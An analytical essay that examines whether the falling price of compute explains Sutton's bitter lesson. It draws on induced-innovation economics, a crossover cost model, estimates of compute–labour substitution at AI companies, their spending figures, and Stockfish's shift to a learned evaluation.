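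Suppose an AI company spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on engineers. An idea that cuts its compute needs by 10% saves $6 million, and one that cuts its engineering needs by 10% saves $4 million. If the two ideas are equally hard to develop, the company should prefer the first, even if compute has become far cheaper over the past decade.

The history of steam power supports Salter. British engineers had some of the cheapest coal in the world but still worked hard to save it. In an article for VoxEU, Allen reports that steam engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and only 2 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth. Britain eventually lost its lead as a result, because engines that burned so little coal were also profitable in countries where coal was expensive.

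Thirtle and Ruttan consider Salter's objection mostly a matter of definition. Salter counted every design that engineers could work out from existing knowledge as an existing method, so very little was left to count as invention. They also describe two replies. William Fellner argued that a firm that expects an input to keep getting scarcer has good reason to start using less of it now. Syed Ahmad imagined a firm that can develop any one of several new methods with the same research budget. The firm picks whichever will be cheapest at the prices it faces, so a change in prices changes what it invents, even though it cares only about total cost.

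Ahmad's reply seems right to me as an answer to Salter's logic, and Fellner's is closer to Sutton's advice.

A developer who expects the price of compute to halve every two years should start work on a compute-intensive method before it is cost-effective, because it may become cost-effective by the time she finishes.

### Acemoglu's answer

In the 1960s, economists tried to formalize induced innovation. They assumed that firms choose whichever mix of improvements cuts costs fastest, with each improvement weighted by its input's share of spending. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, objects in *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014) that real firms want profits over many years, and that the model has no sensible solution once they pursue them. His theory of directed technical change avoids this problem by separating inventors from producers. Inventors develop whatever technology brings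 them the most profit and sell it to producers.

In *Directed Technical Change*, two forces determine how profitable it is to invent for a given input. The price effect favours inventions for the scarce input, because goods made with it sell for more. The market-size effect favours inventions for the abundant input, because they can be used with more of it. Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution between the inputs.

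Suppose compute use grows fourfold while the number of engineers stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, the price of compute halves relative to wages. Four times the quantity at half the price doubles the size of the market for compute relative to the market for engineers, so inventors turn to technology that makes compute more productive. If the elasticity is 0.5, the relative price falls by a factor of 16, and the market for compute shrinks to a quarter of its previous size relative to the market for engineers. Inventors then earn more by making engineers more productive.

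Even in that second situation, the new technology raises demand for compute, because engineers and compute are complements and more productive engineers need more compute to work with. Acemoglu notes that induced changes in technology favour the more abundant input whether the elasticity is above or below 1. In either case, cheap compute should therefore tilt research towards methods that use it.

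Acemoglu finds that scarce, expensive labour encourages technological advances only if they reduce what an extra worker adds to output. If they increase it, as they do in most standard growth models, scarce labour slows progress. In AI, a program that tunes a model's settings automatically may reduce the value of an extra engineer, while a larger cluster of chips may increase it. Buchanan supports the second possibility in an Econlib article, arguing that capital and labour remain complements even when the capital is GPUs and the labour is designing training methods. She doesn't estimate the elasticity of substitution between them, which other economists have tried to measure for AI companies.

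### Choice, direction and selection

The claim that prices explain the bitter lesson can mean three things, which are easy to confuse because in all three, people end up using compute-intensive methods.

Choice means that developers pick the cheapest of the methods they already have, as English spinners did when they bought jennies. This switch can happen quickly, and developers can reverse it if prices do.

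Direction means that people look for new methods because they expect compute to be cheap. The search takes years, but people still know the new methods if prices later change. Moravec did this in 1976 when he planned his research around computers that did not exist yet.

Relative prices can decide between methods through selection, even if no one thinks about prices. Researchers choose different methods out of taste or habit. Those whose methods happen to use an input that keeps getting cheaper do better every year, and eventually others copy them. Experience can then extend the lead of a method that got ahead because of prices. Acemoglu describes a 1969 argument by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz that technical progress mostly improves the methods people already use and similar ones.

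Sutton's history mostly describes selection. The researchers he criticises ignored the falling price of compute. If they had chosen their projects by watching prices, the lesson would not have been bitter. Selection also requires someone to be working on the right method already, which prices alone can't guarantee.

### A crossover model

A simple model shows how falling prices could move a task from one approach to the other. Suppose a developer can reach the same performance in two ways. The hand-engineered route takes L years of engineering at a wage of w, so it costs wL. The general route takes C units of compute at a price of r, so it costs rC. Wages stay constant, and the price of compute halves every T years. If the general route starts out more expensive, the two costs become equal after:

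crossing time = T × log₂(rC / wL)

where r is the starting price. The logarithm counts how many times the price has to halve.

Suppose a hand-engineered method costs $2 million, and a general method costs $64 million but halves in price every two years. The costs are made up, but the halving time is close to Epoch AI's estimates. The general method starts out 32 times as expensive, so its price has to halve five times to match the hand-engineered one, which takes 10 years.

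| Year | General route | Hand-engineered route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64 million | $2 million |
| 6 | $8 million | $2 million |
| 10 | $2 million | $2 million |
| 12 | $1 million | $2 million |

Developers will keep building this system by hand if compute stops getting cheaper in year 6, because the general method will stay four times as expensive. If the price stops falling in year 12 instead, the general method will stay at half the cost of hand-engineering, and developers will have no reason to switch back.

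The starting ratio between the two costs would vary from task to task. By year 6, general methods would have replaced hand-engineered ones on every task where the general method started out less than eight times as expensive. If computing then stopped getting cheaper, the remaining tasks would stay hand-engineered, but none of the others would return to hand-engineering.

Tasks shift back to hand-engineered methods only if compute becomes more expensive or engineering becomes cheaper. In the model, a 28% rise in compute prices, like the rise in B200 rents in 2026, undoes about eight and a half months of falling prices, so it affects only the tasks for which general methods most recently became cheaper.

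Better algorithms make the general route cheaper than the hand-engineered one much sooner. If the general route needs only a third as much compute each year as the year before, and compute prices keep falling, its cost drops by a factor of about 4.2 a year. It then becomes the cheaper route after about 2.4 years instead of ten. If hardware prices freeze at the start but algorithms keep improving, this takes about 3.2 years. Cheaper hardware therefore saves only nine months, so Sutton's "ultimate reason", the falling cost of computation, explains much less of the result. This holds only if algorithms can keep improving at that rate without research needing more and more compute.

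### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that both routes reach the same performance. In 1976, nobody knew a general method for vision that worked at any price, so C was in effect infinite. Cheaper chips could not bring the crossing closer until somebody found a method that could use them.

Conversely, if no amount of hand-engineering can reach some level of performance, the general method wins as soon as somebody is willing to pay $64 million. Open-ended conversation may be such a task, which would help explain why companies have spent so much on compute since 2010 instead of waiting for it to get cheaper.

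The date when the general method becomes cheaper also depends on the level of performance the developer wants. In the chess figures from Thompson and colleagues, a gain of 242 Elo points is associated with ten times as much compute. If a developer aims 242 points higher and the cost of hand-engineering stays the same, the date comes 6.6 years later. In practice, hand-engineering a stronger program also costs more, so the date moves later if the cost of compute rises faster and earlier if the cost of hand-engineering does.

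The general route also needs engineers, which the model doesn't include. If they cost $1 million, the general route becomes cheaper in year 12 instead of year 10. If they cost $2 million, it never becomes cheaper, however far the price of compute falls. Rising wages make the general route cheaper sooner, as long as it needs fewer engineers than the hand-engineered route. If it needs none and wages grow by 3% a year, it becomes cheaper in about year 9.

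Developers in the model must also choose a single route, whereas Deep Blue used both. When developers can mix the two, a fall in the price of compute shifts the mixture gradually, and the elasticity of substitution determines how far. The model leaves out the cost of data and the savings from using one general system for many tasks.

Even with these limits, the model makes the researchers in Sutton's story look more sensible. A researcher who builds the system by hand in year 0 has the cheaper version for ten years. One who starts a three-year hand-engineering project in year 8 is worse off, because the general route costs twice as much as her system when she starts but only about $1.4 million, less than her system, by the time she finishes.

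### The compute curse

Some critics think cheap compute has harmed research in the way that discovering oil or gas often shrinks a country's other industries, by drawing away workers and investment. Economists call this Dutch disease, after what natural gas did to manufacturing in the Netherlands. The critics argue that bigger models bring quick, measurable results that are easy to fund, so money and talent leave slower work, such as research on efficient algorithms or on models that people can understand.

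In the crossover model, rising wages can cause something like Dutch disease. If the boom doubles engineers' pay, the hand-engineered route costs $4 million, and the general route becomes as cheap in year 8 instead of year 10. General methods then take over some tasks earlier only because other companies are competing for the same engineers.

Switching to general methods because compute has become cheaper does not in itself make the results worse. Both methods reach the same performance, and developers switch only when it saves them money. If compute had stayed expensive, they would still be paying $2 million for a system they can now build for $1 million.

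Cheap compute is a curse only if the abandoned route had improvements ahead of it that nobody will now make. Suppose the cost of hand-engineering would have halved every four years after year 10 if people had kept working on it, and compute stops getting cheaper in year 12. Hand-engineering would have matched the general route's cost in year 14 and cost half as much by year 18. Because everyone stopped working on it in year 10, it still costs $2 million.

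A developer who foresaw this could pay people to resume the work. The curse therefore also requires either that the skills have disappeared or that competitors would copy the results she paid for. Both are plausible for basic research, but nobody can observe what researchers would have found with less compute. They might have found better algorithms or just made less progress.

Critics often cite bloated software as evidence, such as chat programs that include an entire web browser to display text. But the company that writes a chat program pays for the engineers, while its users pay for the memory, so the company has little reason to save memory even when memory is expensive. An AI company that runs its own models pays for both. By Salter's reasoning, the more it spends on compute, the more it gains from engineers who can reduce the bill.

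## Do AI companies swap labour for computation as prices change?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff at leading AI companies. In one version of their model, companies very readily replace staff with compute as compute gets cheaper, but in the other they hardly do so at all.

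Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale asked whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips. If researchers and compute are complements, extra researchers, whether human or AI, soon run out of compute to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute also matters for Sutton's argument. If it is high, the falling price of compute has changed how AI companies work. If it is close to zero, companies need staff and compute in fixed proportions, and cheaper chips mostly just lower their costs.

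### How the estimate works

Whitfill and Wu assume that a company decides how much research it wants and then buys the cheapest mix of research compute and staff that will produce it. This gives an equation they can fit to data:

ln(K/H) = constant + elasticity × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The left side is the logarithm of compute per employee, and the right side contains the logarithm of the relative price, so the elasticity is the slope of a straight line. If companies use six times as much compute per employee each time the relative price doubles, the slope is about 2.6. Each company gets its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within a company over time and ignores lasting differences between companies.

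The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, one per company per year, though the years listed for the four companies add up to 25.

K and H describe how a company does research, not what its finished systems contain. A company could use its compute to test thousands of hand-written rules, or employ a large staff to improve a learning method that has no such rules. All four companies had already committed to learning methods by the time their data begin, so the data contain no switch from hand-engineered systems to general ones. A high elasticity would support the idea that AI companies respond to prices, which the contingent reading depends on, but it would be only indirect evidence that prices put general methods ahead.

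### Opposite answers from the same prices

With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data, and the estimate is well above 1 even given the larger error.

The second version assumes that experiments have to grow with the largest models, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs (K_train). The equation gains one term:

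ln(K/H) = constant + elasticity × ln(w/r) + (1 − elasticity) × ln(K_train)

The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. Negative elasticities are impossible in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 after accounting for guesswork, so the estimate is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and staff perfect complements.

A made-up example shows how the same price history can produce both answers. Suppose labour becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute, while training runs and research compute both grow 1,000-fold and staff numbers grow 2.5-fold.

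| | Input: raw compute | Input: frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the input relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
| Amount of the input per employee | Rises 400-fold | Falls to 0.4 of its old level |
| Spending on the input relative to pay | Rises 40-fold | Rises 40-fold |
| Implied elasticity | 2.6 | 0.2 |

Spending rises equally in both columns because they count the same money. In the first column, the company spends relatively more on something that has become cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. In the second, the price has risen instead, and the company spends relatively more because it can't easily do without the thing it is buying.

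The choice between the versions therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can always extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of a full training run, every company can run a thousand times as many experiments and the estimate doesn't change. It would change if researchers had become better at extrapolating, because the price of a useful experiment would then have risen less than we would infer from the size of training runs.

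When they first posted the analysis online, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second version. They reasoned that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the elasticity, but it changed completely. They admitted that this reasoning isn't conclusive, because adding a variable to a wrong equation can make it worse. In the paper, they write that it isn't obvious which version is correct.

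The figure of zero deserves little weight in any case. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so only staff numbers vary. The equation also requires the coefficient on training compute to equal one minus the elasticity, which means a coefficient of about 1.1 here. Whitfill and Wu neither impose this requirement nor report the coefficient. A coefficient of 1.1 would mean that companies lost staff as their training runs grew, but they were hiring fast. Fast hiring alongside much faster growth in training runs, as in the example, implies an elasticity above zero but well below 1.

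### How good are the data?

The one-third ratio comes from a report by The Information on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the underlying figures were $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and that it isn't entirely clear what this split means.

Wu's later work suggests the opposite. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. By this estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, rather than a third as much. The difference in the number of operations performed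 is probably smaller, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments.

If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the error shifts only the constant and leaves the elasticity unchanged. But if the ratio drifted, the estimated elasticity is wrong. In the example above, if research compute had tripled relative to training compute, the elasticity in the first column would rise from 2.6 to 3.1, and the one in the second would fall from 0.2 to just below zero.

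An early reader of the analysis found a related problem with the training data, which come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. On those figures, OpenAI's research compute for 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that a constant shortfall would again change only the constant term, as long as it was unrelated to the relative price, but agreed that it should make people less sure of the estimates. That condition is doubtful because the relative price of labour rose over the period, so any shortfall that also grew over time would be related to it.

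The wage estimates involve guesswork too. DeepMind's accounts give total staff costs for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's give them for 2016 to 2018. For everything else, Whitfill and Wu pieced together salaries from job postings, visa data, news reports and sites such as Glassdoor, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. Their staff numbers don't separate researchers from salespeople. They based the price of compute on cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company was renting.

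Another reader objected that better algorithms also make research compute cheaper, because the same experiment then needs fewer operations. The authors agreed that their raw-compute equation had left this out. The raw-compute elasticity falls below 1 in one of the paper's robustness checks, which calculates the price of compute differently.

| Version (standard error in brackets) | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
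|---|---|---|
| Main result, 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards, 16 observations | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024, 23 observations | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only, 11 observations | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Only price changes linked to local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu's description of all these results as "qualitatively similar" fits the first column poorly, because at 0.89 compute and staff are no longer substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to show whether they are substitutes or complements. Standard errors clustered by company are also unreliable with only four companies.

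For the last row, Whitfill and Wu tried to account for hidden causes. For example, researchers may have become better at using compute, which would raise both their wages and compute per employee even if companies ignored prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the relative price that follows local wages for skilled workers. But local wages also tend to rise over time, so this can't fully separate the effect of prices from other changes in AI between 2014 and 2024.

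The most important of those other changes is that the company had more money to spend. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. If compute became three times cheaper relative to wages in that time, even an elasticity of 2.58 would raise spending on compute only about sixfold relative to spending on staff. The rest of the increase has to come from the company's growth, which brought in far more revenue and investment.

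A company can sign a contract for a data centre faster than it can find and train a thousand good researchers. When revenue jumps, compute per employee therefore rises for reasons unrelated to prices, although in theory a bigger budget buys more labour and compute in the same proportion. The regression counts this rise as substitution. Whitfill and Wu accepted another reader's similar point that the costs of hiring quickly and discounts for buying chips in bulk could bias their estimate.

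### What the companies spend

Epoch AI has estimated how three AI companies divide their spending. It used stock market filings from two Chinese companies and press reports of Anthropic's projections.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | Staff | R&D compute per dollar of staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At least $1.40 |
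| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | $3.00 |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | $2.50 |

Anthropic's staff figure includes all its other costs, so its true ratio of compute to staff spending is higher than 1.4. OpenAI's ratio depends on what counts as research. The Information's figures for 2024 include $700 million for salaries, $1 billion for "research compute" and $3 billion for training models. That is $1.40 of research compute per dollar of salary, or $5.70 of compute if training is included.

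All of these companies spend more on R&D compute than on people. That doesn't mean they replaced people with compute, because a single year's budget contains no change in price to respond to. It does allow a check on models of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about the effects of an Anthropic model:

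software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

This formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If it is right, a company that minimised its costs would spend 82 cents on R&D compute for every dollar of staff cost, whatever the prices. MiniMax and Z.ai spend at least about three times that. Either compute contributes more than the formula implies, or the companies aren't minimising costs in the way the model requires.

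A reader of Whitfill and Wu's original post noticed the same mismatch. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would add far more to its output than doubling its chips, yet Anthropic spent more on chips. By his figures the budget was off by a factor of nine, and he suspected a wrong assumption rather than an extreme elasticity. Whitfill and Wu replied with OpenAI's 2024 figures, which would shrink the gap to less than a factor of four, still large for a method that depends on companies choosing the cheapest mix of labour and computation.

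Anthropic's 2026 figures are much larger. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, mostly on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* reports that the third-quarter bill alone was $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. About $5 billion of that was for short-term capacity, which cost considerably more than the same computing power under multi-year contracts.

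Anthropic paid extra for more compute during the shortage, when rents were rising. A company that could easily swap compute for labour would have bought less compute and hired more people. Some of the compute was probably for serving customers, whose requests researchers can't answer by hand, and hiring takes longer than a quarter. Still, compute and labour look more like complements than substitutes in this episode, at least in the short run.

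Anthropic was paying very different prices for similar computing power at the same time, so a single rental rate per company and year, as in Whitfill and Wu's data, is a crude measure.

In September 2026, Anthropic also started to publish how it divides its R&D compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes one of its reasons, which is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the shares of compute for the week of 13 to 20 July as about 6% for safety work and about 12% for research driven by AI. The figures don't include dollar amounts or staff costs, so nobody can calculate an elasticity from them.

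The 12% creates a new measurement problem, because some of that compute may run AI agents in place of engineers. Company accounts would list it as compute, but it is labour in Whitfill and Wu's model. They assumed that AI did no research before 2025, and their estimates barely change when they leave out 2024, the one doubtful year. The assumption clearly fails for 2026. ITPro reports that some OpenAI researchers use $7,000 worth of AI tokens a day, which comes to $1.75 million each over 250 working days.

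### Why are top researchers so expensive?

AI companies pay researchers a lot, which would seem odd if compute were replacing them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people can have been paid that much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire staff cost about $1 billion from August to December 2025, only ten times one such bonus.

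High pay is possible whether the elasticity is above or below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's model, extra compute makes an extra researcher more valuable at any elasticity, unless the two are perfect substitutes. The elasticity only determines whether the share of the budget spent on staff rises or falls as compute gets cheaper.

By Salter's reasoning, large compute budgets explain much of why a few researchers earn so much. A researcher who could get the same results with 1% less R&D compute would have saved Anthropic about $41 million in 2025. Very few people can reliably do this, and several rich companies want to hire them. Some of their pay may be for what they know about a competitor's methods.

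Whitfill and Wu's data mostly leave out the salaries of star researchers. Where they lacked company accounts, they used the salaries of mid-level research scientists, and their model treats all labour as the same. If pay rose fastest at the top, labour became more expensive relative to compute than they assume. The same growth in compute per employee would then have followed a bigger price change, so the true elasticity would be lower than their estimate of 2.58.

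Compute may also replace one kind of engineer while making another more valuable. Sutton's argument concerns people who write their knowledge of chess or speech into a program. The researchers in the bidding war are presumably paid to choose experiments and improve training methods, and large compute budgets make that work more valuable. If so, their pay should fall when those budgets shrink, whereas if compute mainly replaced their work, their pay should rise when compute becomes more expensive.

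## Could general methods win without cheaper computation?

General methods could win in at least two ways even if the price of computing stayed constant. A developer can spread the cost of training one general model over every task it does. A learned component may also do a job better than a hand-written one in the same time on the same processor, which benefits its user regardless of the processor's price. Both are alternatives to Sutton's explanation, and each fits part of the record better than his does.

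### One model, many tasks

In the crossover model, a single task cost $64 million by the general route and $2 million by hand. If the same general model can do 32 tasks, each of which would otherwise need its own $2 million system, the hand-built systems also cost $64 million in total. A 33rd task would make the general model cheaper, even at today's prices.

Doubling the number of tasks helps the general route as much as halving the price of compute. A developer with four tasks needs three halvings rather than the five needed for one task, so she waits six years instead of ten. Extra users help both routes equally, because copying a program costs almost nothing whether people wrote its rules or a machine learned them.

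The figure of 32 assumes that the model is ready for every task as soon as training ends. In practice, somebody has to collect examples, connect the model to other software and check its output. With those costs included:

tasks needed = cost of the general model ÷ (cost of one hand-built system − cost of adapting the model to one task)

| Cost of adapting the model to one task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
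| Nothing | 32 |
| $0.5 million | 43 |
| $1 million | 64 |
| $1.5 million | 128 |
| $2 million or more | No number is enough |

If the general model costs more to run than a hand-built system, the adaptation cost should also include the extra running cost over the system's lifetime. For a simple task that people do billions of times, the extra running cost alone could exceed $2 million.

The argument also depends on the model matching the hand-built system on every task. If it falls short on eight of the 32, the developer has to build those eight by hand for another $16 million, which raises her total from $64 million to $80 million. Hand-built systems can also share costs. If half of the first system's $2 million goes on tools that all the others can reuse, 32 systems cost $33 million, and the general model needs 63 tasks to break even.

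Cost sharing explains little in Sutton's own examples. Deep Blue only played chess, and the early speech recognisers only transcribed speech. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so the games shared a method but not the training compute. Cost sharing explains large language models much better. Anthropic's $4.1 billion of R&D compute in 2025 would have paid for about 2,000 hand-built systems at $2 million each, but people probably use chatbots for more than 2,000 different tasks.

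### A learned evaluation in Stockfish

Volunteers develop Stockfish, a free chess engine that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). It searches ahead through possible moves and scores how good each position it reaches is. Until 2020, it calculated that score with a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts. Volunteers tuned the formula by running huge numbers of test games on their own computers.

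In August 2020, the project added a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its inputs are little more than the positions of the pieces. A typical move changes only a few of them, so the engine updates part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. Programmers of engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, used this technique first. The technique is a good example of engineered efficiency because it makes the network fast enough for a CPU without building in any chess strategy.

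Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports matches between the engine with the network and the same engine with the formula. Each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. Over 60,000 games, the network version led by 93 Elo, which means it scored 63% of the available points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, it led by 89 Elo.

Both versions had the same time on the same machines. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, the engine typically examines about half as many positions per second with the network. The network version therefore won while examining far fewer positions, contrary to the usual account in which brute force wins by searching more.

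The formula was also still improving before the network arrived. In the very fast games in Stockfish's *Useful data*, the four releases from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 11 gained a total of 207 to 242 Elo, depending on the set of openings. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, gained another 174 to 217. Stockfish's developers credit that gain to the network and to tuning the rest of the engine around it.

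Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, guessed in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), a forum thread, that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to match Stockfish 12. The Stockfish project's measurements make this plausible. In the same fast games, Stockfish 11 gained 41 to 43 Elo from 20% more time. If each further 20% helped as much, it would need 2.1 to 2.5 times as much time to catch up. The real figure should be higher, because each further increase helps less. At Epoch AI's older estimate of hardware progress, a threefold to fourfold gain takes about four or five years.

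The project kept the formula for three more years, mainly for positions where one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough judgement was enough. By 2023 the formula made up about a quarter of the code. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which deleting the formula weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo. A gain that small hardly justifies the volunteer time needed to maintain so much code.

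When the formula was removed, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network. That figure overstates the network's advantage, because nobody had tried to improve the formula since 2020. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a user who ran Stockfish 16 with only the formula found it just 30 to 40 Elo stronger than the last version from before the network. So three years of work on the search had done little for the formula, though by then the developers were tuning the search to suit the network. The original 93 Elo is the fairer measure of what the network added by itself.

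"Equal compute" here means equal processor time, not an equal number of operations. The network depends on vector instructions, which let a modern CPU do many small calculations at once. A formula full of special cases can make much less use of them, so the network probably does more arithmetic in the same time. Equal time is the right comparison for cost, because a chess player pays for the processor and the electricity either way. But the network's advantage depends on processors that can do this kind of arithmetic quickly, and it might shrink or disappear on a 1990s machine.

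### The cost of training the network

The match results also leave out the compute used in training, which was small for the first networks. They learned from millions of positions that a chess engine had already evaluated by searching to a moderate depth. In Stockfish's measurements, the last version before the network examined about 99,000 positions to reach depth 12 from the start of a game, and it searched 2.3 million positions a second. If the training set held 100 million positions evaluated to that depth (the size and the depth are both guesses), labelling it took about 1,200 hours on one processor core, or 50 days. A 16-core desktop could do it in three or four days.

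These evaluations presumably came from engines with hand-written formulas, because there was no earlier network to produce them. If so, the first networks indirectly learned a lot of knowledge that experts had built into the formulas, and the experts' work was part of the effort needed to create those networks.

Later networks were trained on data from Leela Chess Zero, which took more compute to produce. Leela is an open-source engine that learns from games against itself, as AlphaZero does, and volunteers donate the GPU time for those games. The developers trained Stockfish 14's network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions from Stockfish itself. For Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, they could train on more than 100 billion positions from Leela. At the time of Stockfish 14, training the final network took only a couple of hours on a GPU, so most of the compute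 went into producing the data.

A rough calculation gives the scale. The network in Leela Chess Zero's T80 training run, which started in 2022, has 15 blocks with 512 filters each. If every block applies two layers of 3×3 filters to the 64 squares of the board, evaluating one position takes:

15 × 2 × 9 × 512² × 64 ≈ 4.5 billion multiplications

Counting an equal number of additions, that makes 9 billion FLOP per position, so one pass over 100 billion positions takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed would need around 760 hours, which costs about $2,400 at the November 2026 rental price. But Leela's data come from games in which it searches before every move. If each position needed 800 evaluations, as in AlphaZero's training, the computation would cost nearly $2 million.

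An older estimate falls between these figures. In the mailing-list post *On costs of Leela Chess training & Deep Learning economics*, a volunteer estimated that Leela needed about 60 million games to match Stockfish 8. One gaming GPU could play 20,000 games a day and cost $150 a month to rent, so 100 of them could play all the games in a month for $15,000.

The hand-written formula also took years of experts' time and compute for test games, which are easy to overlook. A test of 60,000 games at the speed above takes up to about 500 processor-hours, and most proposed changes to a strong engine presumably fail. The first network could easily have needed less total compute than the formula, but the networks of 2026 almost certainly don't.

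Much of that later cost is shared. In the forum thread *Generating original training data*, the developer of another engine explains that good data takes so long to produce that many programmers use Leela's. So cost sharing helps even within chess, and the two explanations are hard to separate once training becomes expensive.

People have also started putting chess knowledge back into engines. Stockfish 18 gives its network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 adds inputs for pairs of pawns. The best chess engine is still a hybrid, as Deep Blue was, but people now design the inputs and the search, while the network learns how much each feature is worth.

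### Holding the hardware fixed

Stockfish's tests compare two evaluations in one game. Other researchers have estimated how much of the progress over many years came from faster machines. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, which puts hardware's share at half to two thirds.

Chess programs gained around 50 Elo a year for four decades, with about half of that from hardware. Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year, and hardware again seemed to account for around half. Hardware's share was also roughly half for physics simulations. Its share was unclear for factoring large numbers, where the record grew by 5.5 digits a year while computing power increased ten-thousand-fold over two decades.

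The chess estimate is less certain than it looks because estimates differ on how much a faster processor improves play. From one set of ratings, Grace calculates that doubling the speed adds 0 to 30 Elo, while players' rule of thumb was 60. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 Elo for a tenfold increase in computing power comes to 73 per doubling, though some of that gain comes from better software. If computing power grows by 38% a year, as in their chess data, hardware would add 14 Elo a year at 30 per doubling and 34 at 73, or between 28% and 68% of Grace's annual gain. "About half" is a reasonable summary of that range, but not a precise estimate.

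Grace also warns that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved unusually fast. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a calculation that became 43 million times faster, which people would probably not have quoted if it had only doubled in speed. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000, so hardware accounted for only 39% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale.

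A direct experiment avoids some of these problems. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested SAT solvers, which are programs that look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 ran on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

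| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new computer alone added 27 problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. Half of the total gain appeared only when the new solvers ran on the new computer, so any single figure for hardware's share of the gain is somewhat arbitrary. That share is 20% if the computer is upgraded first and 70% if the solvers are, with an average of 45%.

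Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, but the margin is thin. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of a team's three solvers solves it, the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer each solved 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues also chose problems that researchers had often used to tune solvers, which may favour the newer ones, and they caution that other problems could give different results.

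The old solvers differed greatly in how much they gained from the new machine. Siege, from 2003, solved 93 problems instead of 37, but Grasp, from 1996, went only from 73 to 76 despite twenty years of hardware improvements. Sutton's warning about programs that cannot use extra compute applies well to Grasp, even though it is a search program like Siege.

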